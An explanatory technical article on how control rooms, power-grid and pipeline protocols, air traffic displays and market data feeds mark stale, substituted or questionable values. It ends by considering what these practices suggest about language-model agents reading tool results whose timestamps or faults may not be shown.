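# Stale-Data and Data-Quality Indicators in Operator Displays, and What They Predict for Language-Model Agents

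## What it means for a displayed value to be stale, substituted or questionable

A data-quality indicator is anything a display shows or a machine sends with a value so that the user can judge how far to rely on that value. It can be a letter after a number, a change of colour, an age in seconds, or a code that only software reads. Power stations, refineries, pipelines, air traffic centres and trading floors all use such marks because the people who work there act on things they cannot see. For example, an operator who wants to know how full a storage tank is reads a number on a screen. That number reaches her through a chain of devices and programs, any of which can fail while the number still looks normal.

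### One reading, from the tank to the screen

When a tank is 62% full, a sensor responds to the height of the liquid, and a transmitter turns that response into a signal and sends it over a network. Software at the other end converts the signal into a percentage, checks it and writes it to a database, which supplies the number on the screen. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a December 2025 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a similar generic arrangement for nuclear plants. Sensor signals pass through processing units to a logic unit, and operators' displays most commonly draw on these units.

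The number can freeze at any link. If the network drops out, the database may keep the last level it received, and the screen will show 62% until somebody intervenes. That 62% is a *stale value*, meaning that it was right when measured but no newer value has replaced it within the time its use requires. A gauge with a stuck float looks the same on the screen but has a different fault. It may keep sending 62% every few seconds, and each new reading is wrong. The regulators' report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes a stuck gauge that looked like this at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005. Checking the time of the last reading would detect the network failure but not the stuck gauge.

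A frozen reading does no harm while the true value stays the same, which is one reason it can go undetected for so long. NRC traces the combinations of sensor state and actual water level in a pressurizer, the vessel that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure. If the sensor sticks within the normal range, the operator's conclusion is correct as long as the level is normal, and becomes wrong once the level falls. If the sensor fails low, the operator sees an emergency where there is none, and when a real one occurs, she diagnoses it correctly by luck.

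A *substituted value* is one that a person or program has deliberately put in place of a measurement. For example, when a technician removes a tank's level transmitter for repair, someone may measure the tank with a dipstick and the operator may type in 62 so that calculations that need a level can continue. Software can also substitute the last good reading or a typical one. Industrial data standards have status codes for substituted values. The 62 may be accurate when the operator enters it, but it won't change as the tank fills because no transmitter is updating it.

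Other numbers on the screen are *derived values*, which software calculates from sensor readings, so errors in those readings carry over to them. Suppose the tank has one pipe in and one pipe out, with a flow sensor on the outlet only. Software can calculate the inflow by adding the rate at which the level is rising to the outflow. If two points a minute are flowing in and two out, the level is steady. If the level transmitter then begins to drift upwards by half a point a minute, the software calculates an inflow of two and a half. The screen shows a rising level and more liquid coming in than going out, just as it would if the tank were filling. With a flow sensor on the inlet as well, the operator would see a rising level but equal flows, and would have reason to suspect the transmitter. NRC, which uses a similar tank to make the same point, suggests showing derived and directly sensed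 values differently, but adds that much of the safety-critical information in digital control rooms is derived.

Software can look for such contradictions itself. It can reject a level that jumps from 62% to 90% in a minute when the tank cannot fill that fast, compare two gauges, or compare a gauge with what a model of the plant predicts. NRC notes that such checks can confirm the value, show it to be invalid, or fail to decide. If two gauges read 62% and 55%, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If there is only one gauge, there may be nothing to compare it with. A *questionable value* is one whose correctness a check has put in doubt or could not confirm. These two cases differ considerably in practice because an unconfirmed reading will usually be correct.

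All of this assumes that the faults are accidental. The 2023 guide to industrial control system security from NIST, the US standards agency, also lists attackers who block or delay data, or who send operators inaccurate information to hide what they have changed.

### Measurement time, assembly time and age

Whether a value is stale depends on when it was observed. Kopetz (2002), in *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing*, treats an observation as a name, a time and a value that belong together. The record "The tank stood at 62% at 14:02" stays true, but it describes the tank's current level only for a limited time.

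*Measurement time* is the moment at which the world was in the state that the value reports, here 14:02. *Age* is the present time minus the measurement time. Research on communication networks has the same quantity in a formula, which appears in *The Age of Information* (2016) and again in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025):

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the present and u(t) is the time at which the source generated the freshest update that has arrived. Age is not the same as delay. If the control system polls the tank every ten minutes and each reading takes one second to arrive, the delay is always one second, while the age climbs to ten minutes and one second just before the next reading lands. Nor does a network that delivers everything keep the screen current. On a congested link, readings that wait their turn arrive old, and *The Age of Information* favours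 sending the newest one and discarding those still in the queue.

*Assembly time* is when a system packaged or sent the value, which can be much later than the measurement time. Suppose a program compiles a site overview at 14:10, prints that time at the top, and includes a level measured at 14:02. Anyone who mistakes the printed time for the measurement time will think the level was current at 14:10, when it was already eight minutes old.

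Systems can easily introduce this confusion because the time of measurement is often lost in transmission. Lee (2010), in *Real-Time Entities and Images*, notes that if the sender and receiver share no common clock, the sender's timestamp is meaningless to the receiver, which must use the time of arrival instead. The industrial data standard OPC UA therefore provides two timestamps. In the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, the source timestamp comes from the data's origin and passes unchanged between servers, while each server adds its own timestamp for when it received the value or confirmed it was accurate.

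Even with both timestamps, a value's age has to be worked out. In an example from the same page, a device checks a quantity every half second but reports only changes, and it last reported three minutes ago. The source timestamp is three minutes old and the server timestamp is at most half a second old. The server timestamp is the better guide here, because the absence of a report over a working connection means that the value hasn't changed. Once communication has failed, according to the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, the server timestamp shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time the value was last verified is no longer available.

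Age matters because of what the tank may have done in the meantime. Kopetz and Puschner (2024), in *Real-Time System Modeling 2*, lecture slides from the TU Wien, define the error as the value at the time of use minus the value at the time of observation, and put a ceiling on it:

possible error ≤ fastest rate of change × age

A display read at 14:10 shows the tank's level as 62%, measured at 14:02. If the tank can fill by at most one percentage point a minute, the level at 14:10 could be as high as 70%. If it can also drain by up to half a point a minute, the level could be as low as 58%. Any gauge error widens this range.

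By the same bound, a value goes stale when its age exceeds the tolerable error divided by the fastest rate of change. If the level can change by at most one point a minute, an operator who needs it to within two points can use a reading for two minutes. Kopetz and Puschner give figures for a car engine, each with a tolerance of 1%. The oil temperature can change by 10% a minute, so a reading stays fresh for six seconds. The accelerator pedal can travel its whole range in a second, so a reading stays fresh for only ten milliseconds.

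The bound describes the worst case, and the usual error is smaller. If a quantity changes at random, with no tendency up or down, the best estimate is still the last reading, and the typical error grows with the square root of the reading's age, so a reading four times as old is typically off by only twice as much. The bound also requires a maximum rate of change, which things that switch between states, such as valves and traffic lights, do not have. It assumes that the reading was correct when taken, which is not true of the stuck gauge, and that the reader knows the measurement time. If the assembly time is used instead, the formula gives a possible error of zero for a level that may be off by eight points.

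A reader or a program can estimate the current value better from the trend than from the last value alone. If the tank was filling by 0.8 percentage points a minute at 14:02, the best guess for 14:10 is 68.4%. But that is a derived value, and if the screen shows it as a plain 68.4%, it looks just like a measurement.

### How a mark can fail

An operator who acts on the 62% at 14:10 may have gone wrong in any of three ways. The screen may have shown the number with no mark. It may have shown a mark that she didn't notice, because it was a small grey letter at the edge of the screen and she was watching another tank. Or she may have noticed the mark and misunderstood it, for example by reading S as "steady" when it stood for "substituted", or by taking the 14:10 at the top of the page for the time of measurement.

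A value displayed without a warning mark may never have been checked. Under the OPC UA rules, a server that does not support status information reports every value as "Good", so the recipient cannot tell checked values from unchecked ones.

NRC makes a similar distinction between noticing and understanding when it describes operators' work. *Detection* is recognising that something has changed, and *situation assessment* is working out what the change means and what caused it. In simulator experiments that Beare and colleagues ran in 1991, and that the NRC report cites, 70% of the crews' errors were errors of assessment. Those were diagnostic errors in general, so we can learn little from them about marks in particular, but they suggest that getting an operator to see something is only part of the job.

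The remedies differ too. A missing mark has to be added, an unnoticed one made more prominent, and a misunderstood one worded more clearly or explained in training. An experiment in which a faulty reading carried no mark shows how well people detect faults from other information, but not whether they would have heeded a warning. Accidents are harder to classify because investigators often have to guess what the crew saw. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995, its position display did carry a mark, so the question is why it made no difference. An operator can also notice a mark, understand it and carry on. That may be the right decision, since a level reading that is off by up to eight points is good enough if the tank is half empty.

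### Operators, receiving systems and language-model agents

A pump controller may also take the tank's 62% as input and stop the pump at 90%. Such a *receiving system* does not use the colour on the screen. It responds to a mark only if the mark arrives in the data and a programmer wrote code to handle it. OPC UA requires receiving programs to check at least the severity of the status code before they use a value, but a program without this check will still run. An operator can get tired or look at the wrong tank, which a controller does not, but she can also remember that the delivery began at two o'clock and wonder why the level has not moved.

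Language-model agents are a newer kind of reader. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes a text as input and generates what should follow. In an *agent*, the model also chooses actions. It writes a request in a fixed format, for instance for a web search, a database query or the level of a tank. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the answer, as text or structured data, to the model's input for the next step. The answer is a *tool result*, and whatever produced it is a *tool*.

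A tool result resembles a display because it is the model's only information about the tank. It depends on the same chain of sensors, networks and databases, and the same sort of designer has decided what to include with the number. A result that reads "level: 62, time: 14:10" doesn't show whether 14:10 is when the level was measured or when the result was assembled. A live screen normally updates, but a number returned at the third step is still in the model's input, unchanged, at the thirtieth unless the agent asks again.

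Similar failures occur in language-model agents. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, distinguishes faults that an agent can read from faults that it has to infer. A timeout, for example, produces an error message. In "silent corruption", a *silent fault*, the call succeeds and returns a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent. The tank's 62 might come back as 75 or 45, and, as with a stuck gauge, nothing in the result would show that it was wrong.

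AI search services, which answer questions from web pages, also differ in whether they show the age of their data. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined four companies' services and found that only Anthropic's included in its reply the time it fetched each page. For the other three, the researchers could not confidently tell a stale answer from a wrong one. A fetch time dates only the copy of the page, and a tank level quoted on that page may have been measured a week earlier.

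Several decades of displays, accidents and experiments have left one record of how people treat doubtful values and another of how receiving systems treat them. Either might predict what language-model agents do. Agents may behave like operators, since a model reads words and can, in principle, interpret a mark that nobody programmed it to handle, or request a second reading. They may instead behave like receiving systems, since a model does not scan a display and works only with what the tool puts into its input. The two records lead to different predictions when a mark is present and legible but nobody has written a rule for it. A receiving system will always ignore such a mark, while an operator will sometimes act on it, depending on how prominent it is, how busy she is and what she takes it to mean.

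## How control rooms, power grids and pipelines mark doubtful values

Regulators and standards bodies have specified which doubtful values a system should mark and, less often, what the mark should look like. Their documents list the conditions that engineers thought worth marking. The most detailed guidance for screens comes from the nuclear industry. NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), last revised in July 2020, is the handbook that the agency's staff use to review control room designs. Its criteria are not requirements, and reviewers may accept a display that departs from them. A plant's legal duties come from laws, regulations, licences and orders.

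### What a nuclear control room should show

The NRC wants values to appear with a quality indicator, which might read "valid", "invalid" or "unvalidated", or give a numerical estimate. A valid value has passed a check, an invalid one has failed it, and an unvalidated one has not been checked, for instance because a technician has removed the second gauge for repair.

The NRC asks for separate marks for invalid and unvalidated readings because operators can use them differently. Both are questionable, but trained operators may still rely on unvalidated data to judge whether the plant is safe and whether they need to intervene, as long as the display makes the data's status clear.

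The handbook also covers unmarked values. The NRC asks designers to identify which parameters are validated, which would let an operator tell a reading that passed a check from one that is never checked. When validation fails, the operator should be able to call up the individual sensor readings, perhaps on another page, and find the faulty one.

The quality indicator goes back to criteria that NRC issued in 1981 for the safety parameter display, a console that gathers the few readings that define a reactor's safety status. The agency required these consoles after the Three Mile Island accident. The guidelines on invalid and unvalidated data are newer. They come from a research project on faulty digital instruments, for which NRC drew on existing standards, experiments, operating experience and records of failures. The 2002 edition of NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*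 put data quality and update rate under one heading. The 2020 edition has a new chapter on degraded conditions, which the agency added partly to make the topic more visible to reviewers.

Operators should also be able to tell where a value came from. The handbook distinguishes values that are sensed, derived, entered by a person, or "synthetic", meaning that no instrument could sense them, such as the overall status of a safety function like core cooling. If software computes that status from four readings and one of them is faulty, the status light may stay green, and an operator who looks only at the light will miss a mark on the faulty reading.

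### Failed, frozen and slow displays

When a sensor or instrument fails, NRC wants the display to change in a distinct way that shows the information is not valid. The handbook's example for panel meters is a needle that moves off the scale. A number on a screen can't move off a scale, so software has to change its appearance by blanking it or adding a mark.

A display should also show that it is working, and NRC suggests a running date and time for this. If the clock stops, the operator knows the computer has stopped. But a running clock shows only that the computer is still drawing the screen. If the link to the tank has failed, an operator may mistake the clock's time for the time of the measurement.

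Two other NRC guidelines apply to that case. Operators should receive an alert when communication delays slow display updates, and displays should include time information when a task requires judging how current the information is. Applying the second guideline depends on what the designer knows about the task, and a designer who expects the link never to fail may see no need to show a time. Air traffic and trading displays, by contrast, commonly show data ages or delay labels.

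Some alerts may never reach the operator, because NRC advises grading them by how urgently someone must act and sending them to whoever needs them, which may be the maintenance staff. This reduces distraction in the control room, but an operator may then use a reading that a technician already knows to be poor. NRC also wants operators who suspect a problem to be able to request an instrument check that doesn't disturb the plant.

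Operators sometimes freeze a display themselves to read numbers that change too quickly. The NRC asks for an obvious reminder that the display is frozen, preferably one that grabs attention, such as a flashing message. During the freeze, the computer should tell the operator about any significant change in the live data. When she resumes, the display should jump to the present, because continuing from where it stopped would leave it lagging behind the plant. The handbook allows for applications where a user may want to continue from that point anyway, or see a fast replay of what she missed.

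The handbook reserves flashing for items that need urgent attention or action, and warns that flashing text is harder to read. Most quality marks are not that urgent, so they have to use something less conspicuous, such as colour, a symbol or a word.

How often a displayed value should change depends on how operators use it. A number they must read reliably should change no more than once a second. If they only need to see how fast it is changing, it should update two to five times a second. Sensor sampling rates are a separate matter. In the NRC's example, reactor coolant pressure needs a resolution of seconds, while certain radiation levels can be sampled every 30 or 60 seconds, or even every several minutes.

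### How software decides that a reading is doubtful

*Signal validation* means checking a reading before the operator relies on it. The simplest check tests whether the reading lies within the range that a working instrument can produce. Many transmitters send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. For a tank-level transmitter, 4 means empty and 20 means full. A broken wire carries no current, and the usual conversion turns zero current into a level of minus 25%, which a range check rejects.

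The check matters because software often averages several instruments, and NRC warns that the average can mask a failed one. With two gauges at 62% and a broken one at minus 25%, the average is 33%, which looks like a normal reading.

*Analytical redundancy* puts a calculation in the place of a second instrument. Software uses a model of the plant to predict what a reading should be and compares the prediction with the measurement. NRC's example is the flow of coolant through a reactor, which physics ties to two other measured quantities:

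reactor power = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise across the core

The expected flow is the measured power divided by the product of the heat capacity and the temperature rise. In this example, the heat capacity is treated as constant, and the other quantities are percentages of their normal values at full power. If power and temperature rise both read 100%, the flow should also be 100%, so a flow reading of 80% is inconsistent with the other two.

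As with two gauges that disagree, the software cannot tell from the contradiction alone which instrument is wrong. The flow sensor may have failed while the reactor runs normally, or the flow may really have fallen to 80%, in which case the true temperature rise is 125% and its sensor has stuck at the old value. An operator should leave the reactor alone in the first case and act quickly in the second. The software needs another instrument or equation to distinguish the two.

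A model check also needs a limit beyond which the software marks a reading invalid. Suppose a program predicts the tank's level from its flow meters and allows the gauge to differ from the prediction by three points. A gauge that drifts upwards by half a point a minute reaches the limit after six minutes. But if the program restarts its prediction from the latest gauge reading every minute, the gap never exceeds half a point and the drift goes undetected.

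When a program never restarts its prediction, however, small errors in the flow meters add up. If they add a tenth of a point a minute, the program will mark a sound gauge as invalid after half an hour. An operator who has seen several such false marks has some reason to discount the next one.

### The codes that travel with a value

A mark made at the tank can reach the screen only if it travels with the value. Industrial protocols, the shared rules by which devices exchange data, reserve space for it. OPC UA, introduced in the first section, attaches a 32-bit status code to every value. Two of the bits give the severity (good, uncertain or bad), and others give a reason. "Uncertain" covers cases such as a last usable value that is no longer being updated, or a substitute that somebody has written over the live value. "Bad" means that the recipient should not use the value, for example because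 a sensor has failed.

The severity alone can mislead. OPC UA's code for a local override, which typically means that someone has disconnected the input and entered a value by hand, belongs to the "good" group. A pump controller that checks only the severity, the minimum the standard requires, will accept a hand-entered 62% just as it would a live reading.

IEC 60870-5, a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, carries readings between substations and control centres on many electricity networks. In parts 101 and 104, a measured value usually comes with one byte of quality information. Five bits of that byte are flags, and a device can set several at once. "Invalid" means the device found something abnormal in the source, so the recipient cannot use the value. "Not topical" means the last update did not arrive within a set time. "Substituted" means a person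 or an automatic source supplied the value. "Blocked" means something, such as a local lock during maintenance, is keeping the value at its earlier state. "Overflow" means the value is outside its predefined range.

"Not topical" is the closest of the five to a stale value, but it depends on a time limit that engineers choose when they configure the system, and that limit may not suit every use of the reading. Ten minutes may be fine for a daily stock report but far too long for somebody filling the tank.

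DNP3 (IEEE Standard 1815) is common among North American utilities. Three of its seven flags for a measured value show whether the point is online, whether the device has restarted without yet getting a fresh reading, and whether communication with the source has failed. Two more show that somebody has forced the value, either at the reporting device or at one further out. The last two show that the reading is over range or that the reference signal used to digitise it is unstable.

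| State of the reading | OPC UA | IEC 60870-5 | DNP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable | "Bad", often with a reason | Invalid bit | Online flag off |
| Doubtful but perhaps usable | "Uncertain", often with a reason | No general bit | Reference-error flag, for one cause only |
| Not refreshed | "Uncertain" (last usable value) | Not-topical bit | Communication-lost or restart flag |
| Substituted | "Uncertain" (substitute value) or "Good" (local override) | Substituted bit | Local-forced or remote-forced flag |
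| Held on purpose | No direct equivalent | Blocked bit | No direct equivalent |
| Out of range | "Uncertain" (engineering units exceeded) | Overflow bit | Over-range flag |
| Measurement time | Source timestamp, if supplied | Time tag in some message types | Time in some event reports |
| No check could run | No dedicated code | No code | No code |
| Stuck gauge with a normal signal | No code | No code | No code |

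The last two rows matter most for anyone who relies on a normal status. Devices set these codes when they detect a fault, but a stuck float gives the transmitter no abnormal signal, so all three protocols would deliver the wrong level with a normal status.

None of them has a dedicated code for what NRC calls unvalidated data either. OPC UA comes nearest, with a code for a value that software has derived from fewer good sources than required. To show NRC's three marks on screen, an engineer must therefore send the validation result separately or reuse an existing code.

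The protocols also differ in what a marked number means. A value that IEC 60870-5 marks invalid has no defined meaning. When DNP3 marks communication as lost, the number is normally the last one the reporting device received, and an operator could still use it as a starting point for an estimate. Software that translates both marks into a single "bad" loses this difference.

### What pipeline and grid companies must do

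The codes have no effect unless companies use them. Two sets of North American rules impose duties on the companies. The first, section 195.446 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, covers pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. It applies to companies whose staff monitor and control a pipeline from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from remote sites and sends commands back.

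At least once each calendar month, the company must identify points affecting safety that have been taken off scan, have had their alarms inhibited, have produced false alarms, or have held forced or manual values for longer than the associated maintenance or operating work required. When a point is off scan, the SCADA computer no longer collects new readings from it. The company must address the deficiencies it finds.

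The rule thus allows forced values as an ordinary part of maintenance. It addresses values left in place after the job is done, such as the dipstick reading that nobody removes after the technician has reinstalled the transmitter. The rule suggests that the regulator recognised forgotten values as a hazard, though it does not show how common they are.

A monthly review is also slow. A company that reviews its points on 1 March and again on 30 April meets the calendar-month requirement, but a value that someone forced on 2 March could stand for 59 days. A tank filling at one percentage point a minute goes from 62% to full in 38 minutes. Until the review, safety depends on the display marking the value and the operator noticing the mark.

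The rule requires companies to follow API RP 1165, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for pipeline SCADA displays, whenever they add, expand or replace a SCADA system, except for provisions they can demonstrate are not practical for the system they use. The requirement does not apply to an old system that a company leaves unchanged. Companies must also compare displays with the related field equipment, point by point, when they add or move that equipment. This comparison can catch a reading that appears under the wrong tank's name, which no quality code would reveal.

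Power grids have a more direct rule about marking data quality, TOP-010-1(i), which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation issued for companies that operate transmission networks or keep supply and demand in balance. It took effect in April 2018. Each company needs a procedure that includes criteria for judging the quality of its real-time data, a way to indicate that quality to the operator, and steps for resolving data problems with the supplier. According to the accompanying guidance, the criteria might, for example, catch values that are outside a set range, have not changed within a set time, or were entered by hand.

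The standard also requires transmission companies to indicate to operators the quality of the analysis run on the data. This matters because a calculation can fail or go wrong even when its input readings are good. The companies must also monitor their alarm software separately, so that operators are notified when it fails. Otherwise, an empty alarm list could mean either that the grid is healthy or that the alarm software has stopped.

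TOP-010 lets each company choose the form of the mark, so one may use a colour and another a letter. Companies show that they comply by providing procedures and records such as dated logs. These can establish that a control room marks old data, but they do not record how often operators saw, missed or misread the marks.

### One bad reading, from the tank to the screen

Suppose the tank's transmitter loses its connection at 14:02, when the level is 62% and rising. The field unit, a small on-site computer, keeps 62 in memory. Once its time limit passes, it sets the "not topical" bit.

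The mark can be lost in the first message. IEC 60870-5 includes a message type for measured values without the quality byte, and DNP3 also defines formats without flags. Both save a byte per reading, which is useful on a slow link. If the engineers chose such a format for the tank, the control centre receives the 62 without the mark.

If the quality byte does arrive, a gateway may have to translate it into OPC UA, and a programmer has to decide how to translate "not topical". "Uncertain, last usable value" would preserve the meaning. A gateway that translates only the "invalid" bit will pass the 62 on as good. It may also record the translation time as the source timestamp, so that a reading from 14:02 seems to date from 14:10, even to someone who checks its age.

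The control centre's database can store the status next to the number, but other programs have to read both. A program that adds up the stock in four tanks may ignore the status and produce an unmarked total, even though one of the four readings is eight minutes old. An alarm that compares the stored number with a limit of 90% will not sound as the tank fills, because the stored number remains 62. The screen's designer also has to link the status to something visible, or the operator sees a plain 62%.

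If any of these stages drops the mark, only a plain number remains, and later stages cannot restore the mark. As the OPC UA rules show, systems may treat a value without status information as good. NRC's "unvalidated" mark would be a more cautious default, since no check has confirmed a value whose status is missing.

If every stage works, a letter or a change of colour appears beside the 62% soon after the time limit passes. A reviewer can confirm that the letter exists, and an auditor can confirm that the company has a procedure for it, but neither check shows whether an operator in the middle of a delivery sees the letter or knows what it means. The NRC gives one reason to doubt this, warning that people may fail to investigate highly reliable automated systems because such systems seldom fail, and it asks for more prominent signs of trouble in them. The same applies to a gauge that has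 read correctly for years, and the first operator to see its "not topical" mark may never have had to act on one.

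## How air traffic and trading displays mark old or estimated data

Air traffic controllers see old readings on their screens all day, while a control room operator may go months without seeing one. A long-range radar antenna takes about 12 seconds to turn once, and in that time an airliner at 480 knots (nautical miles an hour) covers 1.6 nautical miles. Air traffic authorities have therefore had to decide how far controllers may rely on an ageing position and what they should do when it is too old to use. Trading firms face the same questions about prices, which can go out of date in well under a second.

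### Coasting

Controllers see each aircraft as a symbol with a *data block*, text that gives details such as its call sign and altitude. Software joins successive detections of one aircraft into a *track* and estimates the aircraft's speed and direction. If the detections stop, for instance because a mountain blocks the radar beam, the software can keep moving the symbol at the last known speed and direction, which is called *coasting*. The displayed position is then an estimate based on increasingly old measurements.

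Suppose an aircraft is flying due east at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, when the radar last detects it at 14:02. By 14:03 the software has moved the symbol 8 miles east. If the pilot held his course, the symbol is in the right place. If he turned by 30 degrees straight after the last detection, the symbol and the aircraft have been moving apart:

gap = 2 × distance flown × sin(angle of turn ÷ 2)

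At 14:03 the aircraft is 4.1 miles from where the screen shows it. In US airspace, controllers generally keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart en route and 3 miles apart near airports. The error exceeds 3 miles after 43 seconds and 5 miles after 72. If the aircraft turned towards another that the screen shows 5 miles away, the true distance between them at 14:03 could be less than a mile. The formula somewhat overstates the error because it assumes an instant turn. An airliner at that speed turns only about one degree a second, which reduces the error at 14:03 to roughly 3 miles.

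The software could instead leave the symbol at the last detected position, but after a minute that would be 8 miles wrong for any aircraft that kept flying straight. By the formula, extrapolation gives the smaller error for any turn of less than 60 degrees. But without a mark, a controller has less reason to doubt a coasting symbol than a frozen one, because the coasting symbol keeps moving like those around it.

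The software can also use the filed flight plan, so that the symbol follows planned turns, but it can't follow a turn that the pilot makes to avoid a storm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Section 13. Automation- En Route* lets controllers start a coast track by hand only in this flight-plan mode. The controller must first make sure that the computer holds a report matching the aircraft's current position. Once radar can see the aircraft, she must start radar tracking as soon as practicable. The FAA makes an exception for an aircraft with no stored flight plan, which she may coast in a straight line as a reminder that it is under her control.

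The FAA forbids controllers to use a coast track to separate aircraft, so the track is useful mainly as a reminder. The ban covers both radar separation and nonradar separation, which relies on information such as position reports, times and assigned altitudes. It applies from the first second of the coast.

### Marks that change the spacing

Letters in the data block show the controller when she has lost good surveillance. FAA's *Microprocessor En Route Automated Radar Tracking System (Micro-EARTS) Fused Display Mode (FDM)* (2017) contains one set of these letters. The order is for centres whose computers merge radar with other sources, such as ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Most of the marks come with an instruction.

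| Mark | What has happened | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| ISR | The data no longer support 3-mile spacing | Keeps the aircraft 5 miles from others |
| TRK | The data no longer support radar separation | Tells the pilot that radar contact is lost and sets up nonradar separation |
| CST | The software has lost every surveillance source | Stops using the position for separation |
| ADB | The ADS-B signal is lost, though radar may remain | Acknowledges the mark and tells the pilot if the transmitter seems faulty |

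ISR, short for "increased separation required", shows the approach most clearly. When an industrial display marks a number "uncertain", the operator has to work out how much less she can rely on it. For ISR, the FAA has worked this out in advance, and *Section 5. Radar Separation* gives the required separation as a distance. This is easier to do for a radar screen than for a power station, because controllers use positions mostly for one purpose, whereas different people may use a tank level for billing, planning and safety.

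A newcomer could take the mark TRK as a good sign, since the software is still tracking the aircraft. In the merged display, the FAA guards against this by removing the aircraft's position symbol when TRK appears. When ISR appears, the symbol changes from a light blue circle to a slash. A controller who overlooks the letters may therefore still notice the problem from the symbol, although the slash is also the ordinary symbol wherever 5-mile spacing applies.

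The order also covers two faults in which the data are fresh but may belong to the wrong aircraft. The letters CSMM flash when an aircraft transmits a call sign that does not match its flight plan, and DUP flashes when two aircraft broadcast the same address. The order does not require CST to flash, even though a coasted position is estimated rather than measured.

Coasting puts the aircraft's identity in doubt as well as its position. After a minute without detections, an aircraft at 480 knots could be anywhere within 8 miles of where the radar last saw it, an area of about 200 square nautical miles. After two minutes the area is four times as large. If a radar return then appears in that area, the software or the controller may attach the old call sign to a different aircraft, and the next instruction will go to the wrong pilot. FAA's *Section 3. Radar Identification* therefore bars controllers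 near airports from using a data block in coast status to maintain an aircraft's identity. When any of seven marks, including CST, OLD and TRK, is displayed, a controller also may not treat an aircraft as identified just because it arrived by automated handoff. Whenever identity is questionable, the controller must re-identify the aircraft at once or end radar service.

According to an FAA notice (2012), the letters ADB disappear from the data block after a controller acknowledges them. This keeps the block readable, but a colleague who takes over the position later will not see the letters and has to rely on a briefing or on less obvious signs, such as the hollow circle that the notice also requires beside the aircraft's call sign.

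### Altitudes that nobody measured

Altitude normally comes from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers radar signals, so it can go out of date while the position remains current. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute drops 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation, in 30 seconds. In en route control, the FAA bars controllers from using the automatic altitude for separation when the software's position symbol falls too far behind the radar target or when there is no target.

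If the automatic altitude is missing or unreliable, controllers substitute the altitude the pilot reports by typing it in. The FAA requires an entry when the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude and when the controller clears it to leave that altitude. During a climb to 18,000 feet or above, or a descent from there, the controller must also make an entry at least every 10,000 feet. At 2,000 feet a minute, the typed altitude can go unchanged for five minutes and be off by almost 10,000 feet just before the next entry. This does little harm as long as the controller remembers that it is a pilot's report. She can still separate the aircraft by waiting until the pilot reports leaving an altitude before assigning it to another aircraft.

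The FAA also allows an en route data block to show an assigned or interim altitude instead of a reported one. An assigned altitude records an instruction, so the number stays the same if the pilot climbs through it by mistake.

FAA's *Section 14. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)-Terminal* leaves controllers responsible for identity and separation whatever the equipment shows, so none of these marks transfers responsibility to the software. FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* allows controllers to provide radar service only if they are personally satisfied that the display and equipment are good enough. This rule also covers faults that carry no mark, which is demanding because a controller may have no independent way to check a display that looks normal.

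### Ages that travel with the track

The letters on the screen appear when something passes a threshold, but the computers behind the screen can exchange much more detailed information. *Surveillance Data Exchange* (2004), from the European air navigation safety organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out a format for sending merged tracks, and *Asterix category 062* (2025) details a recent edition. A track message can carry a coasting flag, which the software sets once the latest update is older than a threshold that each system chooses. It can also carry the age of the latest update from each kind of sensor, in steps of a quarter of a second.

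The separate ages matter when only part of the data is old. Suppose an aircraft's transponder fails at 14:02, but primary radar, which relies on echoes instead of replies, still detects the aircraft. At 14:03 the message might give an age of 6 seconds for primary radar and 60 seconds for transponder replies. The coasting flag would normally stay off, because the position is recent. But the altitude came with the last reply and is a minute old, so an aircraft that has been descending at 2,000 feet a minute is now 2,000 feet below the displayed figure. A program can catch this by reading both ages, but not by reading only the flag.

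Each message also includes the time to which the calculated position and speed apply, which is neither the measurement time nor the assembly time. For a coasted track, this may be 14:03:00 even if no sensor has detected the aircraft since 14:02:00. A program that subtracts this time from the present time will wrongly treat the position as fresh. To find out how old the sensor data is, the program has to read the sensor ages.

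Unlike the plain "not topical" bit in the grid protocols, an age also lets each recipient set its own limit on how old data can be. But most of the ages occupy a single byte and cannot exceed 63.75 seconds, so these ages cannot distinguish a two-minute gap from a ten-minute one. The age of reports that aircraft send under contract, a common method over oceans, occupies two bytes and can exceed four and a half hours.

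A zero in one of the format's sensor flags means that the data are recent only if the system uses that kind of sensor. Otherwise the zero is meaningless, like a "Good" status in OPC UA from a server that does not check its values. The format also has flags for a track that may be false and for one that the software has updated from the flight plan because no surveillance data were available. Each centre decides whether controllers see the warning about a possibly false track.

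Another flag marks the last message about a track, after which a display can remove the symbol. How long a track coasts before that point depends on the system. If the software drops the track early, the controller loses the reminder that an aircraft is there. If it waits five minutes, the symbol in the example of the 30-degree turn is about 21 miles from the aircraft.

### Delayed, suspect and indicative prices

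A share price on a free website is often 15 minutes old. Exchanges charge for live prices and commonly let vendors publish delayed ones more cheaply if they add a label such as "delayed 15 minutes". The label gives the data's age, which few control room marks do, but the reader still has to judge how much the price may have moved. For a share that typically moves by 2% over a 390-minute trading day, the square-root rule from the first section gives a typical change of 0.4% in 15 minutes, or 20 cents on a $50 share. Somebody checking her savings can ignore that change, but it matters to somebody placing an order, because a popular share's buying and selling prices may differ by only a cent or two.

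Live prices need another kind of mark, because a price can look the same after its connection fails. Feeds commonly number their messages and send a regular signal, or heartbeat, when there is nothing to report. Software can therefore detect a lost message from a gap in the numbers and a broken link from a missing heartbeat. It can then mark every price on that link as stale, or "suspect" in the terminology of LSEG, a large data vendor.

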